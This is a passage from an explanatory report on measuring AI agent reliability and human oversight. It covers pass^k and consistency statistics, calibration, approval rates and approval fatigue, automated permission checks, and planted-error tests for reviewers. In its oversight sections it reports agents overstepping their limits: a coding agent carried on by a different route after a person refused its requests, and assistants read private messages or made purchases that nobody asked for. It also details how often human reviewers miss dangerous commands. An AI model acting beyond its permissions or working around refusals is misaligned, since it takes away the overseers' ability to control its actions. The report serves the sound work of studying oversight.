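- pass^k: C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The formula for pass^k gives the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. If four of five runs of a task succeed, both runs succeed in six of the ten possible pairs, so the estimate of pass^2 for that task is 0.6. Every pair contains at least one success, so the estimate of pass@2 is 1. Testers calculate each estimate for each task and then average over the tasks.

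Estimating pass^k as (c/n)^k gives too high a value on average. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) explains that this happens because the formula treats a run already counted as a new one. With five runs per task, it would give agent B an expected pass^5 of 48% instead of 33%. Raising the overall success rate to the fifth power is also wrong, because it gives 33% for both agents, although A's true value is 80%.

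Some real agents come close to A and B. Li and colleagues ran each model 20 times on each of 507 tasks in areas such as retail, travel and insurance.

| Model | pass@1 | Tasks solved in all 20 runs | Tasks with mixed results | Tasks never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 82 | 358 | 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
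| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

The success rates of GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 on pass@1 differ by only one percentage point, but GPT-6 Astra solved 231 tasks in every run, while Kimi K3 solved only 68 that consistently. Kimi K3 solved all but 31 tasks at least once.

These counts are a better basis for comparison than the pass^20 figures Li and colleagues publish, most of which use the shortcut. The shortcut raises Kimi K3's pass^20 from 13.4% to 17.6%. The counts may still understate how consistent some models are, because the researchers scored technical faults such as server errors as failures. If a server failed at random in 1% of runs, a model that would otherwise solve a task every time would have an 18% chance of failing it at least once in 20 runs.

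### Run consistency

Rabanser and colleagues measure run consistency, which they call outcome consistency, as the average over tasks of

(2p − 1)²

This score equals 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails on a task, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. Agent A scores 1 on every task. Agent B scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36.

An agent that fails every task also scores 1 on run consistency, so the score means little without the success rate. It also counts only successes and failures. If the shop's agent refunds $240 on one run and nothing on the next, both runs are failures and count as consistent, even though the outcome for the customer is different.

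With few runs, the formula gives too high a value. The observed success rate c/n varies around p by chance, and squaring turns this variation into apparent consistency. The expected excess is 4p(1 − p)/n. For agent B with five runs, that is 4 × 0.16 / 5 = 0.13, so a tester should expect a score of about 0.49 instead of 0.36. A correction removes the excess on average:

run consistency = average of 1 − 4 × (n / (n − 1)) × (c/n) × (1 − c/n)

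Rabanser and colleagues use the uncorrected version with five runs. If one of their scores were 0.70, the corrected value would be about 0.63. Omitting the correction doesn't affect the ranking of models in their study, because every model had five runs, but it would distort a comparison with a study that used 20.

### Where the uncertainty in a score comes from

A score from a test is an estimate, and its standard error measures how far such estimates typically fall from the true value. Part of the uncertainty comes from which tasks the tester happened to choose, and part from how the agent's runs happened to turn out. Milletarì and Kundu separate the two. With M tasks and n runs of each,

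(standard error)² = (between-task variance + within-task variance / n) / M

The between-task variance is the variance of p across tasks. The within-task variance is the average of p(1 − p), which measures how much the outcome varies when the agent repeats a task. Run consistency equals 1 minus four times the within-task variance.

Agent A has a between-task variance of 0.16 and a within-task variance of zero, and agent B has the reverse. With 100 tasks and one run of each, both agents have a standard error of 4 percentage points. Running each task five times cuts B's standard error to 1.8 points but leaves A's at 4, because A gets the same result every time it repeats a task, so only adding new tasks would reduce its standard error.

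Li and colleagues' results show the same pattern. With one run per task, both GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 would have had a standard error of about 2.2 points. Using 20 runs reduced it to 1.55 points for Kimi K3 but only to 2.03 for GPT-6 Astra. These figures imply a run consistency of roughly 0.85 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.5 for Kimi K3.

The formula assumes that the shop wants to know how the agent would do on all the requests it might receive, and that the test tasks are a random sample of those requests. If the shop cares only about these 100 tasks, the between-task part disappears and a single run of agent A is enough. If the tasks are unrepresentative, for example because none involves a voucher, more runs won't correct the result.

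A common mistake is to treat every run as a separate task. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. Treating the results as 400 independent observations gave a standard error of 2.5 points, but the correct figure was 7.3.

### How many runs to do

Adding new tasks usually improves an estimate of the overall success rate more than repeating existing ones. Sediqin and colleagues ran 87 tasks five times each with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found a between-task variance of 0.143 and a within-task variance of 0.040. By the formula above, one run of each task gives a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, and five runs of each give 4.2. Using the same 435 runs on 435 different tasks would give 2.1. However, writing and checking 348 more tasks takes a lot of work, so testers often repeat the ones they have.

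Some tests have only one task, so averaging several runs is the only way to reduce the noise in their scores. *Business Arena* (2026), for example, has each model run a business ten times in the same simulated market. Differences between models account for 64.8% of the variation in scores, and differences between runs of the same model account for the other 35.2%.

Measuring consistency requires repeated runs, and estimating pass^5 requires at least five runs of each task. Even five successes out of five are weak evidence that an agent is reliable on a task, because an agent with a 55% chance of success on each run would succeed on all five about one time in twenty.

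Sediqin and colleagues found that five runs can give noisy results. In their first set of repeats with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the outcomes of 25% of the 87 tasks changed between pass, partial credit and fail. When they ran 50 of those tasks another five times with the same settings, the outcomes of 46% of the 50 did.

When a developer compares two versions of an agent, the number of runs needed depends on the smallest improvement worth detecting. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend calculating the number of runs in advance with a power analysis. For example, a new prompt might raise agent B's success rate from 80% to 85% on the same 100 tasks. The developer would need about nine runs of each task with each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting that change at the usual 5% significance level.

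Testing both versions on the same tasks also allows a more direct comparison. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues count the tasks that became reliable (solved on every run) and those that stopped being reliable. McNemar's test divides the squared difference between these counts by their sum. If 15 tasks became reliable and five stopped, the result is (15 − 5)² / (15 + 5) = 5. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 less than 5% of the time, so the new version is probably better.

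*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests running a task more times when its results vary or mistakes have greater consequences. For the shop, this could mean five runs of a typical request and 50 of a refund request above $200.

### Why live data can't distinguish the two agents

In live use, the agent handles each request once, so the shop never learns what would have happened on a second attempt. The probability that a randomly chosen request succeeds is the average of p, whatever the individual values are. Agents A and B would therefore both get about 2,000 of 10,000 monthly requests wrong, and the shop couldn't tell them apart even with another year of data.

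Sorting the errors by type of request may help staff notice a pattern, such as all of agent A's failures involving vouchers. If they find no pattern, they can't know whether the agent fails at random or whether its failures share something the log doesn't record. Repeat requests from customers don't settle the question either, because they come mostly from people whose first run went badly, and by then the order has a refund or a refusal on it.

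The two agents need different remedies. The shop could send A's 20 kinds of difficult request to staff and leave the rest to the agent. No such list exists for B, so the shop would have to check every result or find out what makes the agent's behaviour vary.

To tell them apart, the shop has to rerun requests in a safe copy of its systems. For each request in a sample of live ones, it restores the database to its state when the request arrived, replaces the payment and email tools with simulated ones, and runs the agent several times. Thinkingbox, the software behind Li and colleagues' test, resets the database before each run and keeps runs separate, so that a refund in one can't show up in the next.

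Li and colleagues use a language model to play the customer and answer the agent's questions, and this model can make mistakes too. They checked 19,390 of its replies with two other models, which flagged 6% as containing claims the task description did not support. About 10% of the conversations with replies had at least one flagged reply. The true figures are probably lower, since human reviewers agreed with the models far less often when they flagged a reply than when they judged it sound. Still, some of the variation between reruns comes from the simulated customer.

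### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University applied 12 metrics to 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The metrics cover consistency, robustness to changes in the task or its surroundings, predictability (whether the agent's confidence matches its results) and safety. They presented the results at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026.

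The researchers tested the models on two benchmarks, τ-bench and GAIA. In τ-bench, an agent serves a simulated airline customer, and the grader compares the final database with the correct one. The researchers used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. GAIA contains 165 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Each model attempted every task five times. The temperature was 0 except for reasoning models, where users can't set it.

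They then changed the conditions. They used GPT-4o to rewrite each instruction in five ways, with the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments found in real messages. In one test, each tool call had a 20% chance of failing, and in another, the tools returned the same data in a different format. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was in its result.

Rabanser and colleagues' main finding is that reliability improved much less than accuracy over the two years, rising moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Run consistency remained low for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models vary more because they can solve a task in more ways.

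Another, simpler explanation is that run consistency depends partly on accuracy, although the researchers describe their metrics as independent of it. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time on every task scores 0.64 for consistency, while one that succeeds half the time scores 0. A weak model can therefore score well because it nearly always fails, and its successor can look less reliable because it has started to succeed on some runs. The researchers make a similar point about GAIA's hardest questions, on which some models were more consistent, probably because they consistently failed.

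### Consistent paths

Trajectory consistency measures whether an agent takes the same path on each run, whatever the outcome. Rabanser and colleagues calculate it in two ways. One compares how often each type of action occurs in two runs, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the proportions are identical. The other compares the order of the actions by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, then dividing by the length of the longer sequence. They subtract each result from 1, so that 1 means identical, and average over all pairs of runs.

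Suppose the refund agent looks up the order, issues the refund and then sends the email on one run, but sends the email before issuing the refund on the next. The proportions of each action are the same, so the first score is 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two substitutions out of three actions, so the second score is 0.33. The order matters because if the payment fails on the second run, the customer already has an email confirming it.

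The models in the study chose similar kinds of action on each run but varied the order considerably. This makes an agent harder to audit, because a reviewer who has read one trace can't assume the next will look like it. But an agent that can take several routes may cope better when one is blocked, and Rabanser and colleagues accept that some users will want to leave this metric out.

### Confidence and calibration

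An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that, for example, it succeeds on 80% of the tasks where its stated confidence is 80%. To measure this, Rabanser and colleagues group tasks by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. The calibration score is 1 minus that average. Suppose an agent's stated confidence is 90% on 50 tasks, of which it solves 40, and 60% on another 50, of which it solves 30. The gaps are 10 points and zero, so the average is 5 points and the score is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95.

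An agent can be well calibrated without showing which results need checking. If agent A said 80% after every task, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the shop still couldn't tell which 20 results to check. That requires discrimination, which means giving higher confidence to successes than to failures. The researchers measure discrimination as the share of success-failure pairs in which the success has the higher confidence. They also report the Brier score, which reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Agent A would score 0.16 if it always said 80%, and 0 if it said 100% after each success and 0% after each failure.

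Calibration improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's, but all the agents remained badly overconfident on τ-bench, where newer Claude models did somewhat better than the rest. Discrimination, which is how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures, did not improve on GAIA. It improved on τ-bench, but only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did noticeably better than chance there. For most of these agents, a rule that sends low-confidence refunds to staff would work little better than choosing refunds at random.

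### Paraphrases, faults and safety

Most models still performed well when a tool failed or changed its format. Rewording the instructions hurt performance more, and the effect varied widely between models. Most leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because an airline agent in τ-bench has only a few valid actions, while a slightly different reading of a research question in GAIA can lead to a completely different search.

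The robustness score is the accuracy under changed conditions divided by the normal accuracy, capped at 1, so chance can lower the score but never raise it above 1. Some of the smaller losses may be noise, particularly on τ-bench. With 26 tasks, the accuracy of an agent like A has a standard error of about 8 points.

Recent models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, and serious breaches were rare. The most common breach was charging or refunding the wrong amount, as in the lamp example. The severity weights are open to question. GPT-4o scores each error from 0 to 10, and its instructions describe 6 to 8 as high severity, with exposed personal data as an example. But the formula counts scores above 5.5 and up to 8 as medium, at half the full weight.

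Rabanser and colleagues list several limitations. The two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and each model ran in only one scaffold per benchmark. The safety results depend on a language model's judgement, and other researchers might reasonably choose different metrics. Setting the temperature to 0 may also make agents look more reliable than they would be at higher settings, which some agents need for their best accuracy.

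### Models released since the study

The newest models in the Princeton study are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Results on Thinkingbox-Bench suggest that some later models are much more consistent. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra each solved nearly half the tasks every time in 20 runs, while GPT-5.4 did so for a quarter. But GPT-6 Astra had a lower success rate than GPT-5.4, so greater consistency does not always come from a higher success rate.

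Agents were still often inconsistent on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Sediqin and colleagues analysed five runs of each of 66 tasks from the benchmark's public leaderboard, treating each agent's earliest run as its recorded result. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 43 tasks on that run but failed 21 of them in at least one of the other four. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 47 and failed 13 of them at least once. The results of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol varied less than those of their predecessors on Terminal-Bench, but Opus 5.5 varied more than Opus 5 on Agents' Last Exam.

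Consistency also depends on what the task requires. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on multi-stage analytical work in which they must decide whether to go ahead, change course or stop. GLM-5.3-Flash was more consistent on tasks where it should go ahead than on those where it should stop, while Claude Sonnet 5 showed the opposite pattern. A company that mainly needs its agent to stop at the right time would not see this difference in an average over all tasks.

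### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

One objection to measuring reliability separately is that better models will make it unnecessary. An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and it would be perfectly calibrated if it always said it was certain. On this view, developers should work on capability, and reliability will follow.

Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only at perfect accuracy. They add that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep designing harder benchmarks. Two agents with the same imperfect accuracy can fail in very different ways, and GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 are an example.

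The objection does become stronger before accuracy is perfect, though, because agents that succeed more often can differ less in consistency. An agent with an average success rate of 80% can have a run consistency as low as 0.36, but the minimum is 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%. Even at a 99% success rate, agents can still differ over a long series of runs, with pass^20 anywhere from 82% to 99%. At that rate, the shop would still have about 100 errors to deal with for every 10,000 requests a month, and it could plan for them only if they kept occurring on the same kinds of request.

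## Human-approval rates and what they show about oversight

An agent's error reaches a customer only if nobody stops it first. In the lamp run, a member of staff took four seconds to approve a $240 refund that should have been $216. That approval counts towards the shop's approval rate in the same way as one made after a careful look at the order.

### Approvals, interruptions and other measures

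When an action needs permission, the scaffold pauses the agent and shows a person a permission prompt, which describes the action and asks for a decision. In the table, a turn is everything the agent does between one user message and the next.

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Approval rate | Prompts that a person grants, out of all prompts that people answer |
| Rejection rate | Prompts that a person refuses, out of the same total |
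| Edit rate | Prompts where a person changes the action before letting it run, out of the same total |
| Override rate | Decisions by the agent that a person later reverses, out of all its decisions |
| Interruption rate | Turns in which a person stops the agent while it is working, out of all turns |
| Escalation rate | Runs that the agent or an automated check hands to a person, out of all runs |
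| Time to decision | The time between a prompt appearing and a person answering it |

The approval rate depends on whether edited actions count as approvals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how Amazon's agent platform separates confirmation, where a person simply approves an action, from return of control, where the person can change its details first. Suppose the shop's staff approve 570 of the month's 600 large refunds as proposed, correct the amount in 18 and refuse 12. The approval rate is 98% if the corrected refunds count as approvals and 95% if they don't.

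Refusing an agent's request doesn't always prevent what the person wanted to prevent. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed a developer who had refused several requests from a coding agent. The agent then stopped asking and continued with a different method, and the developer couldn't tell whether that method respected the refusals. Most approval prompts have only one button for refusing, whether the person means "don't run this command" or "give up this whole approach".

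### Why a high approval rate has two explanations

An approval rate of 98% may mean that the agent almost never proposes anything a person should refuse, or that reviewers have stopped reading the proposals, a problem called approval fatigue.

Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and that two reviewers approve every safe one. The first catches every dangerous prompt and has an approval rate of 99.9%. The second catches only 13.6% of them, as people did in an Anthropic experiment, and has an approval rate of 99.99%. Their approval rates differ by about 0.09 percentage points, even though the second reviewer approves 86% of the dangerous prompts.

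Real reviewers also refuse safe prompts, for example because they would rather do the task another way. If b is the share of prompts that are dangerous, d the share of dangerous prompts that the reviewer catches, and f the share of safe prompts that the reviewer refuses, then

approval rate = (1 − b)(1 − f) + b(1 − d)

When b, the share of prompts that are dangerous, is small, the approval rate depends almost entirely on f, the share of safe prompts refused. f does not measure how well a reviewer catches dangerous prompts. A reviewer who catches every dangerous prompt and refuses 2% of safe ones approves 97.9% of all prompts. A reviewer who catches only 13.6% of dangerous prompts and refuses 3% of safe ones approves 97.0%, and so looks stricter. If both refused exactly 3% of safe prompts, an analyst would need about 600,000 prompts from each reviewer to have an 80% chance of detecting the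 difference in their approval rates.

The approval rate is more informative when bad actions are common and someone has counted them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. A reviewer who approved only the other 11 would have an approval rate of 61%. The 34 people who decided on every action approved about 73%, so they must have approved some of the seven. They approved 40% of these overreaching actions.

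Some of those approvals may have been sensible. Nearly nine in ten people let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which the task hadn't requested but a traveller might welcome. Excluding that action, the figure is 32%.

The two explanations can both be true, because a good agent gives its reviewers little practice at refusing. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that the more an automated system can do by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this argument to AI agents. On this view, a better agent could raise the approval rate while making reviewers less likely to catch the errors that remain.

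### What users of Claude Code approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) contains detailed data on approvals in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic published the data in August to justify making an automated check, instead of manual approval, the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans. The company therefore had a reason to present manual review unfavourably, although few others could have collected this data.

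Users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them before starting work. Anthropic suggests that many users approve commands by reflex, though it accepts that most of the commands are probably safe. The rejected plans show that users do object to some of what Claude proposes. But a plan is easier to read than a command, and users may reject a plan only to ask for a change, so we can't infer from the 39% how many commands they should have refused.

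Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave the approval rate as 93%. The rise to 97% is weak evidence that users became less careful, because many were also changing which prompts they saw. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

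Survey responses also suggest that people vary in how carefully they review permission requests. Of 107 software practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate because few people like to admit it. They also warn developers against treating repeated approvals as a preference, because users may approve requests out of fatigue rather than satisfaction.

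Users who read an approval prompt carefully may still not see what damage the action could do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the user approved a prompt that showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a prompt to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. These are all reports of damage, so they can't show how often approvals go wrong.

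*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that a reviewer sometimes needs information that the action itself doesn't contain. A request to email a spreadsheet to a supplier looks harmless unless the reviewer knows that the agent filled it with customers' addresses ten steps earlier.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study that measured how many dangerous commands people catch. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automated check, a model that reads each proposed action and can block it.

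| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the check caught 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, so the testers would have added very little to the check. This assumes the testers would have behaved the same way with a check in place. They might have read more carefully if they had seen fewer prompts, or less carefully if they had trusted the check.

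Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop may reflect fatigue, but it may also reflect differences between testers, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of that command at random. If it did not, the later group may have contained more people who were careless from the start, since testers who click quickly would reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

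The low overall rate is harder to attribute to chance, which would move it by only about two percentage points in either direction. It is less certain that the rate applies to ordinary users, because the testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command deleted it. Developers with a live database might check commands more closely, or they might be more rushed.

The published results also omit the share of safe commands that the testers and the check refused. A reviewer who refuses everything catches every dangerous command, so a detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate. The 89% is specific to these commands, and the check's accuracy differs on other test sets. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It wrote in its earlier article that for someone who approves every action carefully, switching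 to the check is "arguably a regression".

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that used manual approval with ones that used the automated check. It included only sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was, from 0 to 10, and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A score of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Harm scoring 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

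This result comes from real work, but the rates are percentages of flagged sessions rather than all sessions, so they could differ even if the two modes were equally safe. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions in each mode, and 63 in each involved serious unrequested harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%. The systems might flag automatic sessions more readily because those sessions run longer or contain dangerous attempts that the check blocked.

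Users also chose their own mode. People who preferred manual approval may have been working on riskier systems, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. If users of the automated check took on riskier work, the bias would go the other way. To settle the question, Anthropic would need to assign the mode at random and count harm across all sessions.

### How supervision changes with experience

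In Anthropic's February 2026 autonomy study, about 20% of Claude Code sessions by people who had used it fewer than 50 times ran with full automatic approval, compared with over 40% among people with 750 sessions behind them. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users.

Anthropic suggests that people move from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. If so, fewer manual approvals would reflect a different kind of supervision rather than less supervision. The company also notes that Claude Code asked for approval by default, so new users may have approved every step because of that setting rather than by choice.

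The experienced users were also unusually heavy users. The study covered people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five or more a day. These users may have been comfortable with automatic approval from the start.

The rise in interruptions also depends on the unit, because users could interrupt more often per turn but less often per action. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that one message leads to about five actions by the agent when the user is a novice at the task, and about 12 when the user is an expert. Task expertise is not the same as experience with the tool, but if turns also lengthen from five actions to 12 as users gain experience, a rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns would be a fall from one per 100 actions to one per 133.

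Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than catching mistakes. Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. The agent also stopped by itself to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. An agent that asks at the right moment gives people fewer reasons to interrupt, so a low interruption rate can be a good sign.

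Among Anthropic's staff, human interventions per session fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. People may therefore have stepped in less because the agent needed less help. The approval rates are harder to interpret because there is no matching data on success rates.

Anthropic could examine only individual tool calls for agents that other companies build on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of these calls. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. Anthropic treats these figures as upper limits because the Claude model that labelled the calls sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. But a customer's staff may review the agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

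A single call also can't show whether anyone read the prompt, how long they took or what the agent did before and after. The email with the spreadsheet of addresses would appear as one tool call with a person involved.

### How automatic approval changes the prompts people see

Automatic approval changes which actions reach a person. In the version of Claude Code's auto mode that Anthropic first described, the agent could read files, and edit files inside the project, without a check. A classifier judged riskier actions, such as shell commands and web requests. When it blocked one, the agent usually tried another way, and Claude Code asked a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

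Suppose a coding agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 970 are routine and 30 are questionable. A reviewer who sees them all approves the routine ones and refuses half of the questionable ones, so the approval rate is 98.5%. If the company then lets the routine actions through automatically, the reviewer's approval rate falls to 50%, even though the agent proposes the same actions and the reviewer judges the questionable ones as before.

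Rules can also raise the approval rate. One group in Yan's experiment set rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. Each rule told the assistant to go ahead, ask first or never do it. This group approved 67% of the excessive actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action. Part of the difference arose because "never" rules had already blocked 31 excessive actions, so people had no chance to refuse them.

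That was only part of the explanation. Of all the excessive actions in the group with rules, including those that the rules blocked or allowed automatically, 60% went ahead. Participants in that group saw an average of 11 prompts instead of 18, so having fewer prompts did not make them stricter. The groups were not entirely comparable, because Yan assigned the later recruits only to the group with rules.

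Different products also use different denominators. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the automated check in the coding tool Cursor blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that Cursor interrupts the user at least once in about 7% of chats in Auto-review mode. Neither figure is comparable with the 3% of prompts that Claude Code's users refuse, because most of Cursor's actions never reach the check and a chat can contain many actions.

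In the largest systems, people may review almost none of what agents do, and they can catch problems only in the records that monitors pass on to them. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, calculate from Anthropic's reports that its monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week and that people read about 50 of them. That is one flagged record in 2,000, and at most about one in a million of all records.

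To compare rates before and after such a change, a company can divide by all the actions the agent proposed. It would then report how many the software allowed, how many it blocked, how many a person approved and how many a person refused. In the example with 1,000 actions, the person refuses 15 both before and after the change, so the share the person refuses stays at 1.5%.

### Planted errors and detection rates

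The most direct way to test whether reviewers catch errors is to plant known errors in the agent's output. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this and call the planted errors canaries. The shop could occasionally show staff a request to refund $240 on an order where the customer paid $216, with the payment tool disconnected. The detection rate is the share of planted errors that staff refuse or correct. The shop should also record how often staff refuse correct refunds, so that it can distinguish careful reviewers from those who refuse many requests whether or not they are correct.

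*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 people working with a coding agent. Each person completed six short programming tasks, two of which contained a planted error that the automatic tests did not reveal. In one of these, the program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from a customer's balance. Participants fixed the planted errors in only 28 of 71 cases.

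In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, reviewers rated their confidence that the code was correct at 4 or 5 out of 5. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did at least one check beyond the compulsory tests, but many of these checks could not have revealed the error. For example, running the supplied example again could not help because it contained no refund. Reviewers' confidence ratings and click counts are therefore poor substitutes for measuring detection.

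The detection rate depends heavily on which errors the tester plants. In this study it ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. If the shop plants only refunds to the wrong customer, it will learn little about whether staff notice an unused voucher. Planting only a few errors also makes the estimate imprecise. A reviewer who catches eight out of ten could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

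Planted errors can also change the behaviour they are meant to measure. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden errors when the previous task had failed visibly, but only one of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden error. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. If the pattern is real, a reviewer who spots one planted error may be more alert for the next prompt or two, and tests that come close together will overstate how vigilant reviewers normally are.

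Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed errors to decide when a reviewer needs a break, a different task or more training. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results to judge staff. They also cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less useful once people aim for it. Staff who know about the test may learn to recognise planted refunds without getting better at spotting real mistakes. Each planted prompt also takes time away from a customer's request.

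### Review time

The time reviewers take to decide is much easier to measure, because the scaffold already records when an approval prompt appears and when someone answers it. Mitchell and colleagues propose checking whether review time falls while the approval rate stays the same, and whether it fails to rise as the agent's actions become more complex. Either pattern may mean that reviewers are paying less attention.

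In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They presumably spent some of the extra time repairing the code, so the gap overstates how much longer they spent checking it. People who fixed the error also spent a larger share of the task without typing, perhaps because they were reading. They would therefore appear less attentive than people who missed it if typing were used as a measure of attention.

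Short reviews are easier to interpret than long ones. One second is too short to compare an order, a voucher and a payment, but a ten-minute review may include a break. Reviewers also handle familiar requests faster, so one who speeds up may have become more skilled. If the shop required staff to wait 20 seconds before approving, the recorded times would rise even if nobody used the wait to read.

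### What happened after approval

The shop can also check whether the actions staff approved were right. Suppose a second person uses the full order history to check 100 of the 570 refunds that staff approved as proposed, and finds four errors. That suggests about 23 errors among all 570. Suppose also that the 18 refunds staff corrected and nine of the 12 they refused were wrong. Staff then caught 27 of about 50 errors, or 54%, while approving 95% of requests unchanged.

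This method uses the agent's real errors and doesn't require deceiving anyone, but the estimate is rough. Four errors in a sample of 100 are consistent with a true error rate anywhere from 1% to 10%, which would put the detection rate between roughly 30% and 80%. The sample will also usually miss rare disasters. If one approval in 1,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 100 has a 90% chance of containing none. The shop would do better to check every very large refund and a random sample of the rest.

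An audit takes expert time, and it finds errors only after the money has gone. The second reviewer also needs evidence the first lacked, or they may approve the same mistakes for the same reasons.

Audits matter even more if a developer uses approvals to train the agent. Mitchell and colleagues warn that approvals from tired reviewers could reward an agent for confident summaries that are easy to skim. The agent's approval rate would then rise without its actions improving. They recommend checking approvals against an independent measure of oversight before using them for training.

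## Tool requests outside the agent's scope, and the graders that count them

Staff can refuse only the actions they are asked to approve. The shop's staff see about 600 refunds a month, while the agent makes tens of thousands of tool calls. For the other calls, the shop relies on software to block requests outside the agent's scope and on logs to count them.

### Permission and intent

A tool call can be out of scope because the agent lacks permission for it, or because the user didn't ask for it. Permissions are a list of tools and limits, such as "only the current customer's orders". Software can compare a call with this list exactly, before the call runs. Users often only imply what they want, so a person or a model has to interpret the conversation.

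| | The customer wants it | The customer doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| **The list allows it** | Looking up her own order | Cancelling her order when she only asked when it would arrive |
| **The list forbids it** | Sending a replacement lamp, if the agent may only issue refunds | Opening another customer's order |

The list catches the lookup of another customer's order but not the unwanted cancellation. It also blocks the replacement the customer asked for, so a high count of blocked calls may only mean that the list is too narrow.

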